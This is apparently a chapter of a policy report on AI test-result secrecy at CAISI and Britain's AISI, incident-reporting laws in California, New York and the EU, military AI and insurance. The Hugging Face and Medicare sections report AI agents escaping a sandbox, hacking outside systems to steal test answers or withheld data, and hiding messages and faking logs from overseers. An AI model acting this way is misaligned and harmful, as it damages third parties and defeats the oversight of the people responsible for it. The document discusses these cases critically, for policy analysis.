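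The classified tests and the voluntary framework were both due by 1 August, so a pause tied to that work could have ended in late summer. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, still described the centre as no longer publishing its research.

### Why secrecy might be right

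Officials had a serious reason for caution. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that found thousands of software flaws. The company limited early access to firms such as Amazon and Microsoft, which used it for defensive security work, the Miami Herald reported. Fixing flaws takes much longer than finding them. By November the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

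If a test report showed that a model could break into one brand of hospital software in nine out of ten attempts, a criminal who read it would know which software to attack and which model to use, while hospitals might need months to install a fix. CAISI's results are especially revealing because developers often give it models with weakened safeguards or none. They show what a criminal would gain by stealing the model or getting round its safeguards. Details about biological weapons could be worse, because people's vulnerability to them can't be patched like a software flaw.

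This is a strong argument for withholding methods, targets and specific flaws, but a much weaker one for withholding a grade. Britain's AISI published its results on the simulated Zero Energy network without giving attackers instructions for breaking into a real one. The June instruction also seems to have covered whole reviews, even though some of what CAISI tests is harmless to reveal. For example, NIST's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered mathematics, science and software engineering as well as hacking, and a mathematics score doesn't help an attacker.

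Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, proposed a compromise in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. CAISI could meet his request by publishing a short summary for each model, with the test date and a coarse grade, and giving the details only to the developer and to people who can fix the flaws.

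### Reports on Chinese models continued

On 17 July, five weeks after news of the instruction, NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 23 July CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. NIST's list of the centre's news also includes an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The four most recent model assessments on the list, counting DeepSeek V4 from the spring, are all of Chinese models. The Associated Press description is therefore too broad. The centre has kept publishing about foreign models, but no comparable report on an American model has appeared.

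The Kimi K3 report included results for American models but did not name the models. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, the hacking test used in the report, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

A group average is of little use to anyone judging a particular product. If the group had three models, an average of 76 could mean that all three scored 76, or that they scored 60, 76 and 92. An insurer whose customers all use the same model needs to know that model's score. But an attacker can learn from the average that American models are much better at this than the best Chinese one. Officials were evidently willing to reveal that much, so it is hard to argue that a coarse grade for each American model would be far more dangerous.

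How far should readers trust the Chinese results? For broad comparisons, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score. On the centre's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The simplest formula that fits this is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

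A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and a model rated 400 points above the task's difficulty solves it about 91 percent of the time. This scale makes it possible to compare models that took somewhat different tests. DeepSeek V4's score was similar to what the best American models had reached about eight months earlier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A different selection of tasks could give a different lag.

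These reports call for caution for reasons beyond the Commerce Department's conflict of interest. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a bulletin about the first evaluation, lists adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged. Low adoption matters for competition, but it doesn't make a model dangerous. The comparisons of safeguards also mean less than they seem to. NIST warns in its summary of the GLM-5.2 results that anyone who runs an open-weight model, meaning one that people can download, can get round its safeguards.

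The results don't look like propaganda, though. The centre called GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models, and it found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2. AISI, which has no American industry to promote, put its name to the Kimi K3 findings. Any bias lies more in which models the centre chose to report on than in the scores.

That choice may also have an innocent explanation. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, so keeping the centre's results secret would protect very little. American companies hand over unreleased models in confidence, and might stop if they expected a public report. The American models are also more capable, which makes details about them more useful to attackers. These differences justify silence about unreleased models and about methods, but they don't justify withholding even a coarse grade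 for an American model that millions of people already use.

### The lawsuit over the review rules

The public also can't read the voluntary framework under which companies submit models for review. On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, along with records of the companies involved and the legal authority for the program. On 1 September it sued the White House cyber and science offices, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Allen (2026) wrote for the group, in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that officials were now choosing, without any oversight from Congress, which companies could release their products. That overstates the order's legal effect, because companies take part voluntarily. But a company that has seen the government order a competitor's model off the market may not feel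 free to refuse.

The government first released 132 pages. Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, published some of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) and found almost everything blacked out. Readers could learn little except that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The group then agreed to narrow its request to four kinds of record.

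On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that the government supplied, which gives the date, length and legal grounds for each:

| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
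| A draft executive order from May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and related privileges |
| 28 messages to AI companies about approved early users | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

The government refused to release the information despite an agreement it had made with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for refusing in the documents it reviewed.

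Some of these grounds are reasonable. Foreign spies would learn whom to target from a list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking model, and American governments of both parties protect drafts and legal advice. It is harder to accept the government's claim that it can't release any of the framework, a seven-page document that explains to companies how a voluntary program works. Parts of it may reveal how the NSA sets its threshold, but the government could presumably publish a company's duties and the length of its review without revealing that.

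Protect Democracy did not ask for CAISI's test results, so even if it wins, the public will learn how the government reviews models but not how any model performed. A request for the results would test the administration's reasons more directly, because officials would have to justify withholding each report.

### A small centre close to the White House

In autumn 2026 the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new name doesn't change what the centre measures. Its duties, as listed on NIST's website, include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That duty could conflict with reporting a danger that foreign regulators could cite.

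According to the November Associated Press story, officials had also recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story's sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics fear that the White House could tone down or change findings to please the industry, while supporters think the closer link could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. As with the dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, outsiders have a reason to be watchful but no evidence yet that anyone has altered the findings.

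The centre also has a small budget, though sources disagree about its size. The Associated Press reports $10 million a year, which is the centre's regular allocation from Congress. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million for 2026, because it adds half of a $10 million loan that the centre will spend over two years. Britain's AISI has about eight times as much money by the first count and almost six times as much by the second, so its budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million by either count.

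Lack of money can't explain a decision to keep finished results private, though it can explain why the centre tests few models or writes short reports. The centre also still has the staff to write for the public. On 24 November it released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance that is open for comment until 22 February. Uplift is the extra help a person gets from AI. If 10 percent of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task without AI and 30 percent can with it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Insurers and regulators need figures like this, but the guidance explains only how to measure them.

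### What Britain publishes

AISI has more money than CAISI and more than three times the staff. Like CAISI, it can't force companies to do anything, but other parts of the British government listen to it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI discovered and none that CAISI discovered. CAISI may have found some that the companies left out, but it can't publish its own list.

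Britain's AISI sometimes publishes results that are unwelcome to the companies or to AISI itself. In August, for example, it disclosed that agents in its own tests had acted against real people. Its published hacking results for American models are the best evidence that a government can test closed models, keep their developers' cooperation and still tell the public how dangerous the models are. The results also weaken the security argument, because attackers would learn little new from an American grade for a model that AISI has already said can break into a company network.

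But British ministers have less to lose from bad results. Most of the models in which AISI finds problems come from American or Chinese companies, and Britain's economy depends less on them. An alarming result about an OpenAI model reflects badly on a foreign firm and makes AISI look useful. A fairer test of AISI's independence would be a bad result for an AI system that a British ministry had bought, or for a Google DeepMind model while ministers were trying to persuade the company to invest more in London.

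### How much of this is evasion?

The centre had the results and could have published at least a summary, but the administration promotes the AI industry and had reasons to prefer silence. Another explanation accounts equally well for some of the decisions not to publish, but not for others.

| Decision | Practice | Best explanation so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ending compulsory reports in January 2025 | Non-measurement | Open opposition to regulation |
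| Keeping most American results private before June 2026 | Withholding | Agreements with developers |
| Keeping hacking and biology details private since June | Withholding | Security |
| Publishing no grades for American models already on sale | Withholding | Disputed, and security explains it poorly |

Only the last decision could be evasion. It fits the earlier invented case, in which a test centre grades foreign models and says nothing about domestic ones. It has also lasted longer than the 60 days the administration gave itself to carry out the order.

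The administration's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI is strong evidence against the idea that it wanted to hide the dangers of American AI. Around the time of the instruction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic that led to the withdrawal of Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that the administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Investors could see from these decisions that the government considered some American models dangerous. The decisions also hurt the companies involved, although the administration's quarrel with Anthropic may have made it easier to act against that company.

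Rivalry among officials explains why CAISI stopped publishing about as well as a wish to protect the industry does. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over who should lead the response to dangerous models. An official in such a contest gains from controlling the test results, because CAISI's reports would have given everyone else, including Congress, an independent account to compare with his. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but that the results had little influence on what happened. If so, the people who decided may have had little interest in the centre's findings, published or not.

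The administration is withholding results. It has a good reason to withhold the details, but it has not given a good reason to withhold everything else. Nobody has found memos about its motive like those found at the Atomic Energy Commission. A written copy of the June instruction would help a great deal in establishing the motive, as would the next American result the administration publishes. If that result is flattering and the alarming ones stay secret, evasion becomes the better explanation.

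A buyer of an American model can read AISI's reports, the developer's own documents and private tests, but none of these come from the US agency that has access to American models with their safeguards off and can test them in classified facilities.

### Who would see the results of audits and new tests?

On 29 September leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing", but by November the administration hadn't said how it would check that they were doing it. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that he also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks.

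The accord now has deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

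Audits like these could produce more information than CAISI can, because auditors inside a company can see its incident logs and safety procedures as well as the finished model. But a company that picks and pays its auditor will normally read the findings first, and unless the accord obliges it to pass them on, it can show customers the good ones and withhold the rest. One compromise would be to copy financial auditing, where a listed company's auditor sees confidential accounts but publishes only a short opinion on whether they are sound. An AI auditor could publish a similar opinion, which an insurer could use without seeing details that would help an attacker.

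Several bills would give the testing centre more money or a firmer legal position. As Transformer describes them, two come from the same group of lawmakers' efforts in the House:

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Money for the centre | Up to $20 million | $100 million |
| Legal position | Writes its current role into law | Moves it out of NIST but keeps it in the Commerce Department |
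| New powers | A study of whether it needs any | Licensing the organisations that audit AI companies |

The first bill would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre or change its job. It would do less to get results published, because the centre's current role already allows officials to keep them private. The second bill would require frontier developers to use a licensed auditor, but not to follow its recommendations. Customers and insurers could put pressure on a company that ignored its auditor only if they knew what the auditor had recommended, so publication would matter more. A third proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, would make evaluation compulsory for certain models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service. That would address the lack of testing, but the results could still be kept secret.

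Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because the Commerce Department's mission is economic growth. Moving it would reduce that conflict of interest, but choosing the Defense Department might create another, because it buys AI from the companies whose AI the centre tests. The Defense Department is also more secretive than NIST.

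Wherever it puts the centre, Congress could require it to publish a dated, coarse grade for every tested model on sale in the United States, under the same rules for American and foreign companies. The NSA could block a grade on security grounds, but it would have to tell Congress why, and the centre would publish how many grades the NSA had blocked.

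## AI incident reports: what governments are told and what they release

CAISI runs its own tests, so it has results to publish or withhold. When an AI system does harm outside those tests, officials usually know only what the developer tells them. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers to report some incidents. A real attack in the summer of 2026 showed how much California's law leaves out.

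### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agents responsible were its own. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards on two models, one of them unreleased, to test how well they could hack. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they found an unknown software flaw, got online and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to the broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

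California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, had been in force for more than six months. But Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a report for four kinds of "critical safety incident":

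- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

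OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so only the last kind could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that deception was arguable, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue than it was when Snow testified. Somebody would still have to show that the attack revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet. They object that a company often can't judge such conditions until after an investigation, which a report is meant to help start.

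Late amendments narrowed the law's definition of some kinds of incident to those that had caused actual harm and cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The law's whistleblower chapter still uses a wider definition, which includes the theft of model weights that leads only to property damage.

The amendments were a form of non-measurement, but California adopted them openly, as part of a compromise after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is reasonable for stolen passwords, but much less so for an AI system that attacks another company during a test. The state has since moved to close the gap. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen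 it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The legislature would have to pass these proposals.

### Deadlines, secrecy and fines

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report, which can be very short, gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

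The public can't obtain these reports under California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. California's official page for tracking this requirement, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report yet in late 2026.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A danger like the one at OpenAI would probably appear first in these summaries, but the office must limit access to staff who need to know. The law explicitly lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it contains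 no such permission for the summaries.

New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The reports contain the same four items as California's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Because New York took so much of its law from California, insurers can probably expect individual reports to stay private there too. The office will publish annual reports from 2028, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

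The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" systems used for particular tasks, such as screening job applicants. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. Once a developer learns that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Under the code, reports should cover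 the chain of events and analyze the cause, far more than either state requires.

| | California | New York | EU, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Regular public output | Annual totals, first due January 2027 | Annual report from 2028 | None on incidents |
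| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The figures for New York's fines come from eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1 million in California (0.01 percent of revenue) and $300 million in the EU. California also requires smaller developers to report incidents, but its law sets fines only for larger ones.

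The EU's high-risk rules are meant to produce data about harm from AI in ordinary use, by requiring providers to report deaths, serious damage and violations of fundamental rights to national authorities. The EU postponed the main rules through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Rules for systems that screen job applicants or benefit claims now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and rules for AI inside products such as medical devices apply from August 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The delay probably postpones the incident reports too, because the reporting duty covers only systems that legally count as high-risk.

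The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were not ready, and it also wanted to reduce costs for business. The lack of standards is a good reason to delay design requirements, but a company can report that its system injured somebody without a technical standard.

### One invented incident under three laws

Suppose a large American developer sells a model in California, New York and Germany. In February 2027, during an internal hacking test, an agent built on the model escapes the test environment and attacks a supplier of hospital scheduling software. The agent deletes some of the supplier's records, and hospitals in San Francisco, New York and Hamburg cancel operations. The supplier and the hospitals lose $40 million. On 1 March the developer traces the attack to its agent.

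If nobody is hurt and the agent didn't deceive its developer, neither California nor New York requires a report, because the damage is 4 percent of the $1 billion that would make the attack a catastrophe. Under the European code, the developer must report the attack by 6 March, or by 3 March if the damage to the hospitals is serious and irreversible.

If a patient in San Francisco dies because of a cancelled operation, the incident becomes a loss of control that caused a death. If the developer already knows about the death, it must report the incident to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. But it may not know, because the hospital has the patient's records and the developer has the agent's logs, and connecting them could take months.

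California would include the incident in its annual report of January 2028. Readers might learn that one developer lost control of a model during internal use and that somebody died. They wouldn't learn the size of the loss, which model was involved or whether the developer had fixed the problem. New York's report could describe the same incident just as vaguely. Neither report would give names, so a researcher couldn't tell whether they described one incident or two. The AI Office would have the fullest account, but the Act requires it to protect confidential information and doesn't require it to publish anything about the incident.

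A report of no incidents would be even harder to use. Suppose the law covers ten developers and California counts no incidents in a year. If each developer had an average of 0.3 incidents a year, the chance of seeing none would be

e^(−0.3 × 10) ≈ 0.05

An insurer could therefore be 95 percent confident only that the true rate was below about 0.3 a year per developer, or three a year among all ten. The Atomic Energy Commission's consultants had the same problem with their 1,500 reactor-years. The calculation also depends on the developers reporting everything they should. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Since the Hugging Face attack didn't qualify, a year with several attacks like it could still produce a count of zero.

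The legislature kept incident reports secret because it found that they might contain information that could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. Companies also write more freely when they don't expect their reports to be published. NASA, which has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation staff since 1976, deals with this by removing names before it publishes their accounts of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine safety-critical industries for similar lessons, including when to collect reports of near misses and how to share what the reports contain.

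Incident reports are harder to anonymize in AI than in aviation, because there are thousands of airline pilots and perhaps ten frontier developers. A reader who knew that a model had attacked a hospital supplier in February could probably guess who had developed it. California could still publish the type of failure, a range for the loss, such as $10 million to $100 million, and whether the developer had fixed the cause. These details would be much more useful to an insurer than a count of incidents.

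*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, warns that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures, even when nobody has been hurt. They would let developers send less urgent reports periodically. They also warn that if the duty to report depends on a company's own risk assessments, and those assessments have no minimum standards, the company could avoid reporting by assessing less. Polinsky and Shavell's model of product testing predicts the same response.

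### Washington and the state laws

The federal government has tried to override state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on enforcing those laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order requiring the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so state reporting rules stand unless Congress or a court overrides them.

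SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. California's emergency office can also accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the rule is at least about as strict, even if the reports never go to California. Accepting the federal rule would save companies from reporting the same incident twice. But if the federal agency kept the reports secret, California's annual totals could omit those incidents, so the public might not know how many there were.

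The administration argues that different rules in 50 states would burden American companies, which is a fair argument for one national reporting law. But overriding the state laws without passing a national one would leave American officials with fewer incident reports. Insurers would lose little information at first, because the states have published almost nothing.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

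Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

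In November, at a senator's request, the government gave parliament about 100 pages of emails and text messages that show where the information was at each stage.

| Period in 2026 | Who knew | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had the agent's logs but had not yet documented the breach | 54 days |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI's security team | 29 days |
| 10 to 19 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 9 days |
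| 19 to about 24 September | The prime minister's office and security officials | About 5 days |

OpenAI's team had recorded the breach by 12 August and may have identified it somewhat earlier. The company found it by reviewing billions of agent runs, then emailed a warning in the middle of the night to an address where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia's staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

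Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the delay (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Three other government systems may also have been affected. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026).

The government didn't know about the breach for the first 83 days, so it wasn't evading disclosure then. It might have found the intrusion in its portal's records, but its failure to do so looks like weak monitoring. The following two weeks are slightly more open to question, because the messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. They evidently wanted to control the timing, but they also had to confirm the flaw and secure the portal, and the prime minister disclosed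 the breach publicly within days of his office finding out.

SB 53 would not have required a report of this breach either, because nobody was injured and there was little damage. If the agent had attacked a European portal and its model had been on sale in the EU, the code's five-day limit would have expired by 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI sent its email. But no reporting law would have shortened the first 54 days, because every deadline starts when the company finds out about the incident. OpenAI could warn Services Australia only because it had searched its old logs. If a company never searched, it would not have found the breach, so it would not have missed a deadline.

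The breach prompted a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for a dedicated AI safety law, which the government plans to introduce in 2027.

### Military AI

Governments depend on companies for information about commercial models, but they have the records of their own systems and decide what to measure and publish about them.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. If a police force borrows a military system to search for a suspect, the Act applies to that use. For a purely military system, no EU authority will receive an incident report, and nobody has to enter the system in the EU's database.

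The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exemption: the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a better framework for regulating the use of lethal force. The first is a strong legal explanation, and member states remain free to collect the same information themselves. But some governments also wanted the exemption to be wide. In 2025 the journalists' group Investigate Europe reported that France had pressed for this during negotiations. A government may want to keep control of its security systems without wanting to hide their faults, but the exemption makes both easier.

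In 1983 the US Congress set up an independent Pentagon office, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee realistic tests of new weapons. The director reports the results to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, because the armed services tend to be optimistic about weapons they want to buy. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to about 45 and ended its contractor support. O'Donnell (2025) pointed out in MIT Technology Review's *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems* that the cut came just as the military was adopting more AI.

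Hegseth answered that an internal review had found redundant work and that the cut would save about $300 million a year. The Pentagon still had money for AI, and two months later it awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. CNN reported another possible motive. Shortly before the cut, the office had announced that it would oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project, and this had worried some officials. The armed services still run their own tests, so the cut doesn't prove that any AI system went untested. But fewer independent people are left to check those tests, and Congress may not find out about problems that the lost staff would have caught.

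A more serious case is the Pentagon's silence about a strike in the Iran war that killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February. According to press reports that cite American officials, the causes of the school strike were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

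Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported.

These accounts could all be partly true. If an old database listed the school as a military building, the software could have processed the entry correctly and still helped select the wrong target. A human could then have approved the target after a few seconds. To assign responsibility, investigators would need to know what Maven displayed, how old its data were, who had raised a warning and how long the person who approved the strike had to check. The Pentagon has the best access to the records of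 these facts, and neither an insurer nor a developer can reconstruct them from outside.

Military investigators have good reasons to protect intelligence sources and to take their time, and outsiders can't tell an unfinished inquiry from a finished one that nobody will publish. After an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, the Pentagon released a long, redacted investigation within seven months. By late November, the silence about Minab had lasted longer than that. If the inquiry is complete, its findings are being withheld. Whether that is also evasion depends on the reason, and a redacted summary that gave the inquiry's status would answer much of that question without exposing a source.

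### Lists of government algorithms

Civilian agencies use AI to detect fraud, sort applications and decide whom to inspect. Several governments publish lists of these systems. The lists are useful mainly for helping outsiders work out what to ask about.

Since 2024, British government departments have had to publish records of their more important algorithms in a register. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the register contained only 33 records by January 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had already admitted to the Guardian that the public sector hadn't taken transparency about algorithms seriously enough. The register has grown since then, but departments can leave out details that would help fraudsters or harm national security.

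A register can miss bias that a department has already found in its own system, as a British case shows. The Department for Work and Pensions used machine learning to flag possible fraud among people asking for advances on their benefits. In February 2024, an internal analysis found that the system selected people at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The public learned of this that December, after the Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. The department had hidden which age groups and nationalities were affected, and it had not yet tested for bias by race or sex.

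Officials replied that the differences raised no immediate concern about discrimination because a person always made the final decision. They also said that releasing more detail would help fraudsters. That is a plausible reason to withhold the signals the system uses to detect fraud, but a weak excuse for the missing tests, which the department could have run and kept private. Having a person make the final decision also doesn't remove the bias if officials mostly examine the people the system selects.

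American federal agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI systems. GAO, Congress's audit office, checked 20 inventories in 2023 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Many of the agencies agreed to correct their inventories, and the errors suggest careless record-keeping more than evasion. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish inventories. Even a complete inventory would list only systems and their purposes, with no data on incidents.

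California law also requires the state's technology department to list "high-risk" automated systems in state agencies. In 2025 the department reported that nearly 200 agencies had none. CalMatters, a news site that covers the state government, pointed out that California's prisons scored inmates on how likely they were to reoffend. The unemployment office had also used a scoring tool to look for fraud during the pandemic, and stopped payments on 1.1 million claims, more than half of which turned out to be legitimate.

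This looks like reclassification, because the systems existed and the agencies had decided that they weren't high-risk. The technology department said that it depends on agencies to report accurately and can't see how they use the software they buy. That explains the department's mistake but not the agencies' answers. SB 53 doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't apply to systems that governments use to score people (CalMatters, 2025). If a state agency's software wrongly accused somebody of fraud today, the case would not appear in the emergency office's annual count, and the software might not be on the state's list.

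## How insurers price AI risk without public data

American states keep AI incident reports confidential, and the US testing centre publishes no results for individual American models, so insurers price AI risk mostly from other information. Many are preparing to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies, while a few specialists sell separate AI cover and test customers' systems themselves. Official secrecy could explain part of this caution, but insurers have other problems with AI, most of which would remain even if governments published everything they had.

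### Exclusions and specialist policies

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry comes from policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and Trout and colleagues put it at more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. The insurer hasn't charged for this risk, and the customer may learn only in court whether the policy pays.

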